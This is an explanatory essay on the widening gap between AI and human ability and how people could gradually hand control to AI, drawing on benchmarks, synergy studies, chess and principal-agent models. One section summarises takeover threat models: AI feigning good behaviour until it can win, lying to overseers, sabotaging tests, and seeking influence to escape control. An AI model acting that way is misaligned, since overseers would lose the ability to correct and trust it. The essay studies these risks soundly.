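# The intellectual gap between humans and AI, and the gradual loss of human agency

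## What is the intellectual gap, and how could it cost people control?

The intellectual gap between humans and AI is the difference between what AI systems and people can do in reasoning, judgement and discovery. For most of the history of computing, people were ahead in almost everything except arithmetic and, later, board games. AI systems have since matched or overtaken people in much of programming, mathematics and ordinary office work. As these systems improve, people have more reason to take their advice. An argument dating back to the nineteenth century holds that people could lose control of their own affairs this way, without anyone seizing it. They would hand over decisions one at a time, usually for a good reason, until they depended on systems they could neither check nor replace.

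Researchers disagree about how likely this is. They also disagree about whether it would be so bad, supposing the AI served people well.

### The basic terms

The intellectual gap between humans and AI always depends on the task. A navigation app with live traffic data for every road in the county will beat nearly any driver at picking the fastest route. The driver's sister, however, remembers that their aunt's front door is round the back and that the aunt hates early guests. It makes little sense to ask whether the app or the sister is cleverer overall, and a single score comparing AI with people would hide most of what matters.

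Human agency is people's ability to form their own goals, understand their situation and act to change outcomes. A couple thinking of moving to another town do all three when they decide what they want from the move, look into rents and schools, and then sign a lease or stay put. If one part fails, the others are much less useful. A couple who know what they want and have the savings to move, but don't know that the new street floods every spring, can still move but won't get the life they wanted.

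Dependence means needing another party for something one can no longer do, check or obtain elsewhere with an acceptable amount of time and money. A city household depends on the waterworks because it has no well, can't test for lead at the kitchen sink, and has no second company running a pipe to the house. Someone who takes a taxi to work on wet days doesn't depend on taxis, because the bus still runs. Dependence is a matter of what would happen if the supply stopped or went bad, not just of how heavily someone uses it. The definition mentions time and money because people can, in principle, relearn almost anything given enough of both.

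Aligned AI does what the people it serves intend. If someone asks an aligned assistant for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, it won't book one that leaves at three in the morning and changes planes twice to save four euros, because hardly anybody who asks for the cheapest flight means that. People can still depend on aligned AI. A household would be in serious trouble without the waterworks, even though the waterworks does just what the household wants. Much AI safety research aims to make AI aligned, but if the argument is right, people might lose control to systems that are aligned already.

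### Measuring the gap

Most published comparisons of AI systems use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores rank systems, but it is hard to tell from them how much better one system is than another. A rise from 90% to 95% may reflect a trivial improvement or an enormous one, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

Where two sides can compete directly, the Elo rating does better. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, designed the scale so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If the weaker side is d points behind, its expected share of the points is

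p = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half.

Two equal players (d = 0) expect 1/(1 + 1), or half the points each. At a gap of 400 the exponent is 1, so the weaker side expects 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, about 9%. At a gap of 800 the exponent is 2, and the expected share is 1/(1 + 100), about 1%. The number 400 is a convention that makes every additional 400 points multiply the odds against the weaker side by ten. Since p is a share of points rather than a chance of winning, 9% over a hundred games could mean nine wins and no draws, or eighteen draws and no wins.

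The curve flattens quickly. Falling 400 rating points behind lowers the weaker side's expected score by 41 percentage points. The next 400 lower it by about eight, and the 400 after that by less than one. Someone 800 points behind would need hundreds of games to tell from the results alone whether the opponent was still getting better.

The gap between humans and AI has been widest for longest in chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, and within about a decade programs on ordinary hardware could beat anyone. The highest rating any person has held is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Computer rating lists put the best engines above 3500. Taken at face value, that difference of more than 600 rating points means Carlsen would be expected to score under 3% of the available points in games against them.

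Subtracting a human's Elo rating from an engine's isn't strictly valid, because Elo only fixes rating differences among players who meet each other, directly or through shared opponents. Adding 500 points to every engine on a list would change none of the predictions within that list. Human and engine ratings come from separate pools, and very few rated games connect them. The gap is certainly huge, but its exact size is unknown.

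Chess also has a result at the end of each game, which most human decisions lack. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed a measure for more ordinary work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The measure is similar to Elo's, with tasks as the opponents and longer tasks as the stronger ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at four months, which would be an eightfold rise in a year.

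A model with a horizon of eight hours still fails half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, so it can't simply take over a person's working day. Human time is also a rough measure of difficulty. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers on paper takes a person quite a while, but machines have done it easily since the 1950s.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

By November 2026, AI models had performed at gold-medal level in the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students, and had contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention both feats in *Humanity's First Exam*, then test models on questions that most people would find trivial, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team, most of whom work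 at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 prompts in families of four closely related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a family.

Much of that fall is expected by chance, since a model that errs at random on 3% of questions will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who plans to rely on the model every day. Failures of visual perception made up 73% of the remaining errors, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text.

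People who work in the field call this unevenness the "jagged frontier", because the line between what AI can and can't do takes in some very hard tasks and leaves out some easy ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, uses the phrase. It reports how much of the company's own research is now done by its AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

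These are large gains for seven months, but researchers changed what they delegated over the period, so part of the rise may come from people getting better at choosing tasks for the agents. The averages also cover very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

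People directed more of the work than you might conclude from these numbers, at least until the summer. OpenAI found in an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

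METR found a similar split in its update of 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite, some of which require judgement. In one judgement task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

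Training methods explain this pattern fairly well. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. This works best where a computer can do the scoring, as in mathematics and code. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, or to many of the decisions that shape people's lives, because success may take years to show and people may never agree on whether it was achieved.

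Assessments of how well AI does practical work are also mixed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who studies AI at the Wharton School, asked whether the newest public model from the AI company Anthropic was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He answered "almost". He found expert work in many places, but also parts of many tasks where the model fell well behind people. He thinks the weak spots are no longer a matter of simple errors, which seems a little generous given the leading models' mistakes with coffee mugs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that top its own capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

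In late 2026 people still have an edge over AI in judgement, but it would be rash to rely much on that lasting. OpenAI interviewed some of its researchers, who credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, or at least with the ideas the company sampled. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce some of the key insights. The Rundown AI quotes one of them as having "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

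### The argument in five steps

Deference is adopting another party's judgement in place of one's own. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over it, with or without that right. A patient who signs a consent form has formal authority over the operation, but the surgeon usually has real authority because the patient follows the surgeon's advice.

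Suppose that a bank gives its loan officers an AI model that recommends which applications to accept.

1. Deferring to AI gives better results than deciding oneself. A loan officer looks back over the cases in which she and the model disagreed and finds that the model was usually right. From now on, her overrides cost the bank money on average.
2. Real authority follows knowledge. The officer still signs every loan. But she can't tell a sound recommendation from a poor one, so she approves whatever comes up on the screen, and in effect the model determines who gets a mortgage.
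3. Unused judgement and skill fade. After five years without working through an application from scratch, she would do it badly. Her younger colleagues never learned how.
4. Competition spreads the pattern to institutions. A bank that keeps slow human review loses customers to banks that have dropped it. Ministries, newspapers and armies have rivals too.
5. People can no longer check or reverse it. Nobody left at the bank can say whether the model's recommendations have drifted, and going back would mean rebuilding a profession while competitors carry on without one.

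The steps reinforce one another. The gap can widen because the model improves or because the officer's skill fades, and as her skill fades, deferring to the model becomes even more sensible. No one in the story makes a foolish choice, since the officer follows the evidence about her own accuracy and the bank follows its customers. Telling people to be more careful therefore wouldn't help much.

But the chain could break in several places. If people keep noticing things the AI misses, blind deference never becomes the best policy, and they have much less reason to let their skills go. If skills fade slowly, or if an afternoon of practice each month is enough to maintain them, the bank can go back to relying on people whenever it likes. The last step also requires nearly every bank to have switched, because a bank that no longer knows how to lend can hire people from one that does. These conditions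 may well differ from one line of work to the next, so the amount of control people would lose may differ too.

Parts of this pattern are already visible at AI companies, which use these tools more heavily than almost anyone. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to coding agents instead, and one team has stopped holding the sessions, OpenAI reported in September. People turn to the agents because they find them valuable. In a company survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would, hypothetically, give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI.

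People can end up relying on AI even to measure how much work they have handed over to it. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work after a general instruction, with people supervising. The Rundown AI points out that the estimate relies partly on ratings Claude itself generated.

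These are the kinds of small changes one would expect to see early on if the argument were right, but none of them amounts to lost control. OpenAI's engineers could presumably restart their office hours next week, and the survey answer harmed nobody.

### How this differs from a sudden takeover

The better-known fear about advanced AI is a takeover. In the usual version, an AI system acquires goals that its makers never intended, behaves well while people can correct it, and then acts against them once it is strong enough to win. People could identify which system was responsible and roughly when it acted. Most proposed defences try to prevent this scenario by giving AI the right goals, catching deception early and containing systems that researchers don't trust.

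Gradual loss of control has no such moment. Someone with the formal right to hand over authority approves each transfer, and the AI may be aligned throughout. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to whole economies, cultures and states.

An AI takeover and a gradual loss of human control would have different warning signs. Signs of a coming takeover would appear mainly in the behaviour of AI systems, such as lying to their overseers or sabotaging tests. A gradual loss would be easier to see in the behaviour of people: how often they overrule the AI, whether they are right when they do, and how well they cope when it is unavailable. People would also find it easier to unite against an AI that openly attacked them than against a helpful one, because each person has their own reason to keep using an AI that helps them.

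The two dangers can also combine, because a hostile system would have an easier time in a society that had stopped checking what its machines do. But a gradual loss of control leaves more time to notice and change course, and it can stop halfway. Societies already depend on power grids and sewers that few people understand, and they have mostly kept control of them through engineers, regulators and lawsuits.

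### Where the idea came from

Samuel Butler set out much of this in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator visits a country that has got rid of its machines and reads the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it. The treatise warns that machines are developing far faster than animals or plants ever did. It predicts no uprising. People tend machines because they benefit from doing so, and whoever neglects them falls behind, so that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". If every machine vanished at once, along with everything machines had made, the treatise estimates that humanity would be extinct in six weeks. Butler's contribution was the idea that dependence could grow out of mutual advantage and competition. He was half joking, and he saw how hard it would be to decide which machines to destroy. The Erewhonians destroyed every invention of the previous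 271 years, but they agreed on that cut-off only after a long argument over whether to spare a type of laundry mangle.

E. M. Forster added the loss of understanding. In his story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in private cells, and a worldwide Machine feeds them, entertains them and carries their conversations. Each technician knows a small part of it, but "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". When it starts to fail, people complain to a committee, then get used to the spoiled music and stinking bath water. The Machine isn't trying to harm anyone, but when it breaks down nobody can repair it, and the people who depend on it die.

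Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried that people could understand their machines too late to control them. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a 1960 article in *Science*, he granted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built. But a machine that acts much faster than its operators think may have done the damage before they grasp what it is doing, much as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. People could then keep the right to intervene, and even the ability to understand the machine, and still have no effective control. Wiener concluded that they had better be very sure of the purpose they put into such a machine.

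In his essay "What failure looks like" (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how people could gradually lose control to AI. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure, but many things people care about are hard to measure. For example, lowering the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier than helping them find out what is true. Christiano argued that as AI grows more powerful, the measurable goals diverge further from the real aims, while human reasoning becomes less able to compete and correct the problem. He called this "going out with a whimper". The essay also describes a second, more abrupt failure, in which AI systems that have come to seek influence break away from human control during a crisis.

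Christiano's machines pursue the wrong targets, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked what would happen if the targets were right. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that people could decline even if researchers solved the problem of controlling AI, and he called this decline "enfeeblement". Every generation so far has had to teach the next how to keep its civilisation running. If machines can run it, that practical need disappears. Years of hard study may seem pointless to each individual when a machine already has the skill, but if everyone reasons this way, humanity gives up its autonomy. Russell compared this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each herder sensibly adds one more cow and together they ruin the pasture. He doubted that engineers could fix it and thought the remedy would have to be cultural, with people continuing to value ability for its own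 sake.

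## When does human judgement stop improving on the AI's?

The loan officer in the five-step argument began to defer because her overrides were losing the bank money. Her case rests on the first step, that deferring to AI gives better results than deciding oneself. If the model is more accurate than she is, deferring should beat deciding alone, but she could also combine the model's recommendation with her own judgement. If the combination reliably beats the model alone, she has a good reason to keep thinking, and the later steps of the argument have little support.

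### Synergy and augmentation

Human-AI synergy is the case in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Augmentation is a lower bar, which the pair clears by beating the person alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, write the two as

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

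where P is performance on some task, H is the human and A is the AI.

In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time. An AI system was right 73% of the time, and people who saw its predictions were right 69% of the time. Augmentation, the improvement over people working alone, was therefore 14 percentage points. Synergy, the improvement over the better of the two working alone, was minus four points, so the AI would have done better without human involvement.

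### What the experiments found

The hotel reviews come from the largest body of evidence on the question before the current generation of AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

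Converting each result into Hedges' g allows hotel reviews to be compared with X-rays. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a small correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of −0.23 means an average score 2.3 points lower. It does not show whether those 2.3 points matter to anybody.

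On average, the human-AI pairs performed better than the person alone (g = +0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two different situations. When people were more accurate than the AI, the pair did better than people alone (g = +0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The team behind the hotel experiment also ran a bird-identification task with the same interface and an AI of the same 73% accuracy. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

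Some simple arithmetic makes the losses less surprising. Suppose the bank's model gets 90 of 100 applications right and the officer gets 80. Both are right on 75, both are wrong on 5, and they disagree on the other 20, where the model is right 15 times. If the officer always knew which of them to believe, she would get 95 right, but if she always insisted on her own view, she would get only 80. She can correct the model's errors in five cases and introduce new ones in fifteen, so she must choose correctly in three out of four disagreements just to match the model. If the model improves to 98 out of 100, she can correct at most two errors. Ciancarini and Pareschi call a person in this position an "asymmetric error channel".

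The type of task mattered too. Tasks in which participants chose from a fixed set of options showed losses (g = −0.27). Tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes this could easily have been due to chance. Both findings suggest a loss for the loan officer, since she is making decisions and the model is better at them than she is.

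The figure of −0.23 may slightly understate the value of combining people with AI. The researchers picked "the better of the two" after seeing the results, and luck tends to inflate the higher of two noisy scores. An employer has to choose between the person and the AI beforehand, when it may not be obvious which is better. Also, in over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three of the experiments divided the job between people and AI in advance.

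The experiments also predate current models, but so far better AI has not made a better partner. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35, or −0.20 without the outliers. Synergy was higher where people and AI divided up the work, but that comparison was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments may explain the result.

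The synergy figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because nobody reported how the AI performed alone in the rest. The papers also had to be peer-reviewed, so few if any can have tested the models of late 2026. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and the human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

### Would people do better with practice?

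The participants in the older experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical study, they attended one session, made about 30 decisions without a practice round, and never found out which were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found only 10 in which participants received outcome feedback, meaning they were told the correct answer after deciding.

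Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (g = −0.31). With both, it tended to be positive (g = 0.3), but the 95% credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, and the estimate was based on only 24 effect sizes. This may be because explanations make an AI more convincing whether or not it is right, and people need feedback before they can discount the bad explanations.

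No study in the set compared participants who were given feedback with participants who were not. Berger and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. They also looked at three datasets that recorded individual decisions, and found that people learned to follow the AI where it performed better when the task gave them informative signals.

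That is sensible behaviour but an odd defence of human judgement, because someone who learns to copy a more accurate AI every time only raises synergy from a negative number to zero. To get above zero, a person must learn to spot the AI's mistakes, and it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that.

Feedback is also worse in many real jobs than in the laboratory. A loan officer could work for a decade without getting the sort of training that a participant labelling birds gets in an afternoon, because a mortgage can take years to go bad and the bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

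### Why two good judges can make a bad pair

Combining human and AI judgements is hard even for judges who have no human weaknesses. Those weaknesses may add to the difficulty. People get tired and overconfident, and some show automation bias, accepting the machine's output despite signs that it is wrong.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) considers fixed rules that turn the probabilities given by calibrated judges into a yes or a no. If a calibrated judge gives many loan applicants a 90% chance of repaying, 90% of them will repay. The paper proves that any rule that doesn't in effect follow the same judge every time will do worse than even the least accurate judge in some possible set of cases.

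A sensible rule for combining human and AI estimates can fail. Suppose a loan officer and a model each estimate the chance of repayment for 70 applicants, and the bank averages the two estimates and approves anyone whose average is above 50%.

| Applicants | Officer's estimate | Model's estimate | Average | Number who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50 |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | 65% | 4 |
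| 10 | 40% | 90% | 65% | 4 |

The officer and the model are both calibrated. The officer gives sixty applicants a 90% chance of repaying, and 54 of them would. She gives ten others a 40% chance, and four would. The same holds for the model.

On her own, the officer approves 60 people, of whom six default, and rejects ten, of whom four would have repaid. She makes ten mistakes, and so does the model on its own. The average of their estimates is above 50% for every applicant, so the bank approves all 70. Twelve default, which is two more mistakes than the officer or the model makes alone.

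The averaging rule goes wrong because it treats the more confident judge as more trustworthy when the two disagree. Each judge's 90% estimates were accurate overall mostly because of the easy applicants, where both judges agreed. When one judge says 90% and the other says 40%, the actual probability is only 40%. The bank can't tell from a judge's overall calibration how often that judge is right in a disagreement.

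The proof generalises this to any rule that sometimes overrules each of the judges. For each judge, Peng and colleagues construct a set of cases in which the rule does worse than that judge and no better than any of the others. When they pool these sets, the rule does worse than every judge.

The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions scored by the number of correct answers, and only rules that use nothing but the stated probabilities. It also concerns only what a rule can guarantee, so averaging may still work well on most of the cases a bank meets.

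More information can overcome this limit. A bank that recorded past disagreements would notice that fewer than half of the disputed applicants repay. It could then reject all 20 and make eight mistakes, fewer than either judge. Combining judgements can also help when the judges' errors are independent, which is why a jury's majority can be wiser than its members. Peng and colleagues also allow one exception: it is always safe to follow a calibrated judge who is completely certain. They suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. But the guarantee doesn't hold for a judge who is only 99% sure, and people who feel certain are not always calibrated.

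### Chess, where the gap kept growing

Chess offers a longer test, because people began teaming up with computers before the machines were clearly better and continued long afterwards. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov proposed that humans and machines play as partners. He recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) that the aim was the highest level of chess ever played. In 1998 he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consulted a computer during the game. "Freestyle" tournaments later allowed any mixture of people and machines.

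The most famous result came in June 2005, when two amateurs from New Hampshire, rated 1685 and 1398, won a freestyle chess tournament with three ordinary computers and four commercial chess programs, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they beat a team with a Russian grandmaster. Some grandmasters in the field were rated about 1,000 points higher than the amateurs, a gap at which the weaker player would expect to score about 0.3% of the points. Kasparov's explanation was that skill in running several programs could make up for weaker chess.

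Shoresh (2024) writes in *Modeling the Centaur* that such teams, known as centaurs, outperformed the best humans and the best machines alone between 2005 and 2008. Their moves are less clear evidence of an advantage. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a stronger program from 2013 to check the moves in roughly equal numbers of performances by freestyle teams and by computers. Freestyle teams gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's choices, but they did slightly worse than the computers on average error size. People probably added something in those years, but less than the legend of the two amateurs suggests.

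As engines improved, winning became harder even for the best players of correspondence chess, who have days for each move and may use any computer they like. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with a score of plus 12, three points clear of the field. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with plus 2, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. He explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that he used to win by out-researching opponents and finding moves beyond the engines' horizon. Engines built on neural networks made that nearly impossible within about two years.

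The Correspondence Chess League of America lists between 119 and 127 draws among the 136 games in each of the finals from the 29th to the 32nd. The 33rd ended in August 2025 with 126 draws. Tani (2025) records in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that the other ten games were wins only because a former champion had died during the event. Ten players shared the title.

All those draws don't prove that people now contribute nothing. If both sides play almost perfectly, a small human advantage would not show in the results, and nobody entered an unattended engine for comparison. Edwards said in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023) that computers still fell short at long-term planning in blocked positions, and that his best ideas were human ones that the computer had checked. In one game, which ended in a draw, he spent 37 moves forcing his opponent to push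 a single pawn.

Shoresh's own experiment suggests that a weaker player can still contribute. He paired Leela, a very strong engine, with Maia, a program trained to play like a person, and found a high potential for synergy in principle. But the team needed a way to choose between the two, and a network trained to do this chose better than a chess expert. So even the job of judging when the human is right may pass to AI.

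Ciancarini and Pareschi cite tournament evidence that once chess teams use strong engines, the human players' chess ability predicts results less well, and their skill in selecting and tuning engines starts to matter. They expect people to remain useful for setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions even after human input on moves starts to hurt the team.

### Doctors with AI

Medical trials are a fairer comparison with everyday decisions, and they mostly show the same pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, then a leading model. Doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher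 than the doctors without it, so the doctors who used it gained little of the improvement it could have given them.

The group's next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested 92 doctors on how they would manage a patient, a task that often has no single correct answer. This time doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it, which is clear augmentation. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so there was no detectable synergy, though that comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference either way.

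Both trials used written summaries, so somebody had already examined the patient and decided what was worth writing down. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers nearly 40,000 real visits to clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI tool that ran in the background and alerted them to possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This setup is close to the one that Peng and colleagues recommend, with the AI catching mistakes. The study can't show whether the clinicians' judgement improved on the AI's, because the AI never treated anyone by itself. GPT-4 is also old by late-2026 standards. None of these studies could show whether doctors' own skills would fade over the years.

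### What less accurate people can still add

The first step of the argument holds up well for decisions where the AI is clearly more accurate and the person can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Even then, the person may have something to contribute.

People supply goals. A model can estimate the chance that a young couple will repay a mortgage, but how much risk the bank should take to help first-time buyers isn't a forecast, so a loan officer can't be less accurate than the model about it in the way they can about repayment. In all the experiments above, somebody chose the scoring rule beforehand.

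People also know things that the AI doesn't. The officer may have heard that the applicant's employer is about to close, just as the sister in the navigation example knew about the aunt's front door. Such private information can justify overruling a model that is far better on average. But it gives less reason to leave decisions to people than it seems to, because the officer could type what she has heard into the system and let the model weigh it and decide.

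People who are less accurate than an AI can still improve on its judgement, even without special knowledge, if their errors are independent of its errors. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, two officers are each right 80% of the time, and all three err independently. A majority vote among them is right 92.8% of the time, more often than the AI alone. The officers improve on the AI as long as its accuracy is below 16/17, or about 94%. Above that, the AI is more likely to be right even when both officers disagree with it. If there are three officers, and all must agree to overrule the AI, the limit rises to about 98%.

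Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers statistically combine independent human and AI judgements. But human and AI errors are seldom fully independent, because the same cases tend to be hard for both. The errors become even less independent once people see the AI's answer. In 236 of the 370 comparisons in the 2024 analysis, participants could see the AI's output while deciding. A bank that wanted useful second opinions from its officers would need to hide the model's recommendation until they had recorded their own.

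## Who really decides when the adviser knows more than the person in charge?

A bank can make its loan officers record their own opinions before they see the AI's recommendation, but someone still has to decide when the two disagree. Officially, the loan officer decides, because she signs. The second step of the argument is that her signature matters little, because real authority belongs to whoever knows more. People made the same complaint about human experts long before AI, and economists have since built models precise enough to show when it is justified.

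### Ministers and their officials

In *Bureaucracy*, written in the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described the political master as "a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this was true of a monarch, a parliament or a whole people who could hold referendums and dismiss officials. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. In one respect an absolute monarch was the weakest master, because everything he knew came from his officials, while a constitutional king could at least learn from public criticism of them. Officials increased their advantage by keeping secrets, and they naturally preferred a parliament that knew little.

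Weber argued that being indispensable doesn't necessarily put experts in charge. He pointed out that slaves were indispensable in economies where free people shunned work, yet they had no power. A society could likewise be unable to do without AI and still control it.

Frederick knew what he wanted but couldn't get his officials to do it. The loan officer, by contrast, doesn't know what to decide, though the bank would carry out whatever she chose.

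### A model of rubber-stamping

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem. It builds on Weber's idea that one person can have the right to make a decision while someone with more information controls it. Shareholders can outvote a board, the board can overrule the executives, and the executives can overrule their divisions, but each often approves whatever the level below proposes.

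Economists call the person in charge the principal and the person who works for them the agent. Suppose a bakery has fallen behind on its loan, and a loan officer at the bank must choose among several rescue plans. One is best for the bank, and at least one is so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing. The plans look alike until someone studies them. The officer is the principal, and her adviser, an AI model, is the agent.

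- B is what the bank gains from the plan that is best for it.
- E is the probability that the officer becomes informed, meaning that she learns what every plan would yield. Otherwise she learns nothing.
- e is the probability that the adviser becomes informed.
- α is congruence, the share of B that the bank can expect from the adviser's preferred plan. At α = 1 that plan is as good for the bank as the best one.
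- g(E) is what it costs the officer, in time and effort, to become informed with probability E. Each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last.

If the officer is informed, she picks the best plan and the bank gains B. If only the adviser is informed, she accepts its proposal, because an expected αB is better than nothing. If neither is informed, she does nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

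u = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

The adviser in effect makes the decision when it is informed and she isn't, so its real authority is (1 − E)e.

To see how hard she will work, suppose she raises E slightly. In the extra cases where she is now informed, she gains B but gives up the eαB she could have expected by relying on the adviser. She keeps studying until the cost of a little more certainty, g′(E), equals the difference:

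g′(E) = (1 − αe)B

The better the adviser, the larger αe is and the less she gains by finding out for herself.

For a worked example, let g(E) = cE²/2, where c sets how costly study is, and let B/c = 1. The condition becomes E = 1 − αe, which makes the adviser's real authority αe². Holding e fixed gives these results:

| Congruence (α) | Adviser informed (e) | Officer decides (E) | Adviser decides | Nobody picks a plan |
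|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 80.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 64.0% | 14.4% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 52.5% | 45.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 14.5% | 81.2% | 4.3% |

The officer has the same right to overrule the adviser in every row, but the adviser's real authority rises from 8% to 81% as it becomes more capable and better aligned with the bank.

A more capable adviser has a proposal more often and gives the officer less reason to look for herself. Because both effects increase the adviser's real authority, each equal gain in capability adds more authority than the last. At α = 0.9, raising e from 0.35 to 0.45 adds about 7 percentage points, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 adds about 16.

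The officer's payoff, net of effort, rises from 0.52B in the first row to 0.87B in the last. The average value of the plans rises only from 0.84B to 0.88B, so about nine-tenths of her gain is saved effort. In this example, real authority moves to the adviser at least as much because deferring saves the officer effort as because the adviser knows more.

An adviser doesn't need to be especially well aligned to gain authority. The officer's effort depends only on the product αe, so she checks an adviser with α = 0.6 and e = 0.95 slightly less than one with α = 0.9 and e = 0.6. The first adviser has real authority in 54% of cases and the second in 32%. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds a similar trade-off using a different method. Delegating decisions to a somewhat misaligned but very capable AI may be worthwhile, because its abilities can give the person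 better options than they would have had alone.

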